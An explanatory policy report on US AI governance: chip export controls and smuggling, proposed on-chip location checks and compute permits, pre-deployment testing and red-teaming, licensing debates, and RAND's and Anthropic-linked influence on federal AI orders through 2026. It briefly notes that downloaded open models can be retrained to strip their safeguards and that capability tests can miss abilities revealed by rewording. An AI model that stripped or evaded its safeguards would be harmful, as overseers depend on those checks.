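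The package has met resistance in China and the United States. China objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tiahrt argued for a defense bill that would not harm the American AI chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls when he met Xi Jinping in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal called Scott the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, though Congress still had to pass the final bill.

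The main strategic objection is that controls may help China build the industry they are meant to hold back. As a precedent, Dewey Murdick of CSET told the House committee that when the United States restricted dealings with China in satellites, Japanese and European firms developed satellites free of American rules and took market share. He still thought controls could work, but only if allies acted together, and he thought Congress should monitor the results and adjust.

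China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before the 2022 controls, though the controls did give Chinese chipmakers customers who might have preferred Nvidia. The objection that controls help China's chip industry therefore counts more against bans on chips than against controls on equipment. China still cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, because only the Dutch firm ASML sells them and the Netherlands doesn't allow their export to China.

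Smuggling is a more immediate problem. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If the allegedly diverted goods were all eight-chip servers worth about $300,000 each, they would contain more than 60,000 chips, twice the number needed to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. In June the Commerce Department announced that it had closed a possible loophole for exports through third countries.

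### Controls built into the chips

Matheny also proposed research on controls inside chips to prevent anyone from developing large models without safety and security safeguards. He called this a "moonshot", and it is much harder than checking a chip's location.

A chip needs only a secret cryptographic key to have its location checked. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

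A chip cannot detect whether a model has safeguards, because it performs the same kinds of multiplication either way. One possible design would make chips stop after a certain amount of computation unless the developer obtained a digital permit, which a regulator would grant only after checking the safeguards. The hardware would then enforce a licensing system. This design would not affect chips already in use.

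The security objection is that anyone who stole the keys to such a system might be able to shut down data centers. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors would help hackers, shortly after Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected back doors in the H20. Customers also have reason to worry about privacy if a chip reports on their work. These objections are strong against remote throttling and permits but much weaker against a location check, which doesn't need access to the customer's data or the ability to turn the chip off.

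The Chip Security Act takes this more modest course. It would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, such as inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Three companies that develop location technology, and stand to profit from the bill, as Sputnik noted, wrote to Congress in support of it. They argued that better verification would speed up export approvals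 and increase sales.

How much the act would achieve depends on which option the Commerce Department chooses. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examined the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and periodic inspections alone could meet the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, objected that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first, and argued for inspections at random or at very short notice. A statement from the company would be even weaker than inspections. Even the strictest option, a signal from the chip, would meet only half of Matheny's March request, because it would show where exported chips are but not what their owners do with them.

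## What testing and regulation did Matheny ask for, and whose interests did critics say it served?

Matheny's requests for regulation became more specific over four months. In *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (February 2023), he asked for six changes to intelligence work, such as collecting more information on foreign AI companies, but none would have placed a duty on an American AI company. In March he asked Congress to consider a regulatory framework. In June he told the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee that developers should assess a model's risks before training it, and run safety evaluations and red-team tests before deploying it.

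### Tests before training and before release

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Testers might choose a dangerous ability, such as writing exploits, give the model tasks that need it, and compare the scores with those of skilled people. Red teamers also try to get around the model's safeguards. Before training, a developer can only predict what a model might be able to do, based on the size of the training run and the results of earlier models. That prediction is still useful because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, even if the company never releases it.

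In his June statement, Matheny did not specify who would run the tests, what result would count as a failure, or who could then stop a release. But he recognized that the methods were immature, and the first of his research "moonshots" was a general way to evaluate safety and security before deployment. A test of biological knowledge reveals little about a model's hacking ability, so testers need a new test for every danger, and they may not think of every danger. They also can't prove that a model lacks an ability, since a model that fails a task may succeed when someone words the request differently. Matheny suggested funding some of the research through prizes, which pay only for results and spare small firms the work of applying for grants.

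He also wanted NIST to have enough resources to apply its AI Risk Management Framework and to participate fully in writing international standards. NIST had published the framework in January 2023 as voluntary advice on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Representative Ted Lieu, who liked the framework, said it was general enough for any company to adopt. Because it is so general, a company can follow it and still have no reliable way to measure whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

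Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, objected to the word "trustworthy", which was in the title of Matheny's statement. According to the House committee's hearing record, he said the word gave human qualities to "just a piece of software". He also disliked talk of AI having values, and wanted lawmakers to be specific about what they meant. Matheny answered that people trust seatbelts and antilock brakes that behave as predicted in a variety of environments, and Obernolte agreed that this could be measured.

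The answer works well for brakes, whose designers know roughly what roads and weather to expect, but less well for a general-purpose model, which people use in ways its developer never considered. Matheny's second moonshot, research on agents that "persistently follow a set of values in all situations", also used the kind of language Obernolte wanted to avoid.

### Regulating uses, and the cloud-contract proposal

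The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, asked Matheny whether the government should regulate particular uses of AI, as the Department of Transportation can for self-driving cars, or restrict development more broadly. Matheny replied that with large general models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases", so testing them was essential. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face compared AI to software and preferred that governments regulate specific uses of both rather than either technology in general.

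Delangue's approach makes sense where an agency already oversees the activity. A banking regulator can judge a lending model without knowing everything else the model can do. But nobody asks a regulator for approval before writing malicious code, so regulating uses gives an agency no point at which to intervene. Testing the model is the more plausible approach to the dangers Matheny had described to the Senate, and agencies could still regulate uses.

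Matheny suggested imposing the tests, like customer screening, through federal contracts with cloud companies. A cloud company would have to require tests from every customer training a large model. He again compared this to the Common Rule for research participants.

The Common Rule is only a loose comparison, because it covers research that a federal agency conducts or supports, including work by partner institutions, while the cloud condition would apply to projects with no government involvement. The Common Rule also requires an ethics board to approve most studies before they begin, and Matheny proposed no equivalent board.

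A condition on rented computing power would also have missed Meta's Llama models, the best-known open-weight models of 2023, because Meta trained them on its own chips. The legal basis was uncertain without a new law. Federal courts had recently stopped the Biden administration from enforcing a vaccine requirement on many contractors because they thought the president's power over purchasing did not extend that far.

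The proposal would also have cloud companies police firms that compete with them. Shahin Farshchi, a venture capitalist, testified at the same hearing that Google and Microsoft were investing in AI startups on condition that the startups spend the money on their investor's computing services. If Google and Microsoft, rather than an outside body, also checked the startups' safety tests, they would gain more power over the startups.

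### The commercial case for testing

Matheny presented testing as good for business. He argued that government involvement in safety standards had made American aircraft, cars and medicines safer, which won customers' trust and helped American companies lead those markets. He said a major AI accident could have the opposite effect, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. Rumman Chowdhury, then a fellow at Harvard, made a similar argument from her experience advising large companies. She said that when they decided not to use an AI system, 99 percent of the time it was because they could not reliably predict what it would do.

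The 99 percent figure is presumably an impression, not a count, but the argument is convincing for risks that fall on the buyer. A hospital suffers if its diagnostic software is wrong, so it has reason to pay for software that has passed good tests. Matheny told Representative Yadira Caraveo, a doctor, that such tests should compare the software with current medical practice.

The argument is much weaker for biological and cyber weapons. A company that buys a model to write reports loses nothing when the same model helps a stranger attack someone else, so it has little reason to pay extra for a model that has been tested for that danger. Developers will probably do too little of this testing unless a rule requires it.

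### Did Matheny ask for licensing?

In his March 2023 written statement, Matheny asked Congress only to "consider" a regulatory framework, and in June he asked for reports and tests. He did not ask for AI models to be licensed in any of his four written statements that year. In the April statement, "licensing" refers to sales of chips.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat at the June hearing, asked the witnesses to compare licensing, under which a company needs permission, with registration, which would let the government oversee companies and prevent harm. Lofgren leaned toward registration because she feared that Congress knew too little to design a licensing system for such a fast-changing technology. Only Chowdhury answered, saying that onerous licensing would stop students from experimenting and that whether a product needed a license might depend on how many people used it.

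Matheny's proposals resembled registration with compulsory testing. Whether compulsory testing is a form of licensing depends on what happens after a bad result, and the industries he cited as models differ on this. Regulators must approve a new drug before a company can sell it and a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Carmakers instead certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall later.

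Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny at the White House, built on Matheny's testimony that September but went further. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) called for an independent assessment of each frontier model, like the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. Models that failed could be "held" until their developers had fixed the problems. Because a private company needs a license to launch a rocket, Alstott was effectively proposing a licensing system.

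### Open release

Matheny was firmest about testing when Representative Brian Babin asked how to keep research open without endangering national security. He recommended requiring red teaming and evaluation before anyone released the largest models openly, because afterwards the country would be "unable to take it back". Although a company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, and those people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

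Delangue replied that secrecy slows the United States more than it slows China. He also argued that openness helps outsiders find biases a model's builders missed. Lieu, who said he generally supported open source, asked how the country could stay ahead if competitors could copy everything. Delangue answered that most recent progress, including ChatGPT, had come from openly published research.

That is a good argument for publishing research, but releasing a model is different because anyone who downloads it already has the system, while a paper's reader still needs chips, data and skill to build it. Matheny also asked for a test before release rather than a ban, and only for the largest models. Delangue listed staged releases, which leave time for testing, among Hugging Face's safeguards, so their positions were fairly close.

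An American testing rule would not stop developers in other countries from releasing models. By 2026, two House committees had opened a joint investigation into the spread of Chinese AI models, according to Tech Policy Press's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

### RAND's part in Executive Order 14110

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND researchers had strongly influenced the reporting requirements in Biden's order. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* quoted Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND center on biological and technological threats, objecting to Politico's "conspiratorial tone" and saying of advising policymakers, "It is literally what we do." DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that the House Science Committee wrote to NIST that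 month with concerns about how research from groups like RAND might influence the agency's work on AI safety. Matheny had asked the same committee in June to make sure that NIST had enough resources.

In July 2024, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, was investigating the influence of tech money on federal AI staff. In a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz demanded an account of RAND's role in the order and a list of everyone at RAND who had worked on it. He cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, and claimed that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in testimony by a senior RAND official, who was Alstott rather than Matheny.

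The text of the order, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), supports only part of that claim:

| Subject | Matheny, June 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before deployment, by an unspecified tester | Independent assessment before and during training and before deployment | Developers report their red-team results |
| Holding back unsafe models | Not proposed | Proposed | Not included |
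| Preventing theft of models | Through contracts with AI developers | Required of frontier developers | Developers report their precautions |
| Screening cloud customers | All customers training large models | Anyone running a very large computation | Foreign customers only |
| Sharing safety problems | Not proposed | Safe harbor for companies that share them | No general safe harbor |
| Screening DNA orders | Not proposed | Required of suppliers | A condition of federal research funding |

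The order covers most of Alstott's subjects, including DNA synthesis, which is not on Matheny's June list. But it is usually weaker, and it omits the power to hold back a model, which would have mattered most to companies. Similar wording doesn't prove that RAND was the source. Nevo noted that companies had promised the White House that they would protect their models from theft, months before RAND's report on the subject.

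In September 2025, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting Biden's order but that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise on request. Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. Both accounts can be true, since Matheny could have known about his staff's work without taking part in it.

### Open Philanthropy and Anthropic

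Cruz said Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. RAND takes in more than $300 million a year, so the grants were a small share of its income, but they could have paid for much of its work on AI. Politico described Matheny and Alstott as well-known effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and many of its members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe.

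Critics drew opposite conclusions from these ties. That October, Fortune (2023) discussed an earlier Politico report on AI fellows working in Congress and federal agencies on salaries funded by Open Philanthropy. Critics in the Politico report feared that attention to long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules to restrain tech firms. Cruz thought the order regulated too much and would discourage innovation and protect established companies. He also linked RAND to what he considered government censorship, citing its federal contracts for research on misinformation, which has little to do with testing models.

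Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its connection to the industry is through its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz. He was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he transferred a stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

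Matheny had a more direct tie to Anthropic. He was one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose and remove a growing share of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as having no financial interest in the company. Anthropic announced their names in September 2023, the month before Biden signed the order. So Matheny was helping oversee an AI company while his staff were advising on rules for it.

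Matheny left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's explanation that he wanted to preempt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz's letter, written nine months later, wrongly lists him as a current member. Resigning was sensible, but he did so after the order, when the possible conflict had already existed for months.

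None of this shows that RAND's advice was a favor to Anthropic. The order's main reporting requirement applied to Anthropic and its largest rivals, but not to smaller companies. Alstott's independent reviews fit Cruz's theory better, because a rich company can more easily afford a long delay, but the order didn't include them. Matheny also worried about engineered viruses long before Anthropic existed. As the Washington Examiner acknowledged, donors often support people who already agree with them. Wealthy donors' money still gives them influence, because it helps determine which experts have the staff and time to draft policy.

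According to the Examiner's documents, while Matheny was at the White House he recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown center Matheny had founded, under a law that lets outside institutions keep paying staff on loan to the government. Buchanan then helped design the chip export controls, which Anthropic later urged Trump to keep. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his government work. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

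### Federal testing in 2026

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, his administration said the order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies (Fortune, 2025). By May 2026, after alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, officials wanted more testing of advanced models. Chowdhury told Fortune (2026) that this was "a 180". The new emphasis was on immediate threats to national security, which had also been the focus of Matheny's main argument.

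The industry did not welcome the change. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had played key roles in lobbying against an order that May. This counts against a simple version of Cruz's theory, in which big technology companies want federal oversight because it protects them.

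In June Trump signed an order anyway. It directed officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework that could give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Matheny had wanted compulsory testing. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The government's actions that month were much less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime". Export rules can require a license before foreigners use a technology, even inside the United States, and a public AI service cannot easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6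 at the government's request.

In October, the legal publication Lawfare concluded in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the result was licensing in practice. Drug companies know what evidence a regulator expects and can challenge a refusal, but AI companies have much less guidance. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.
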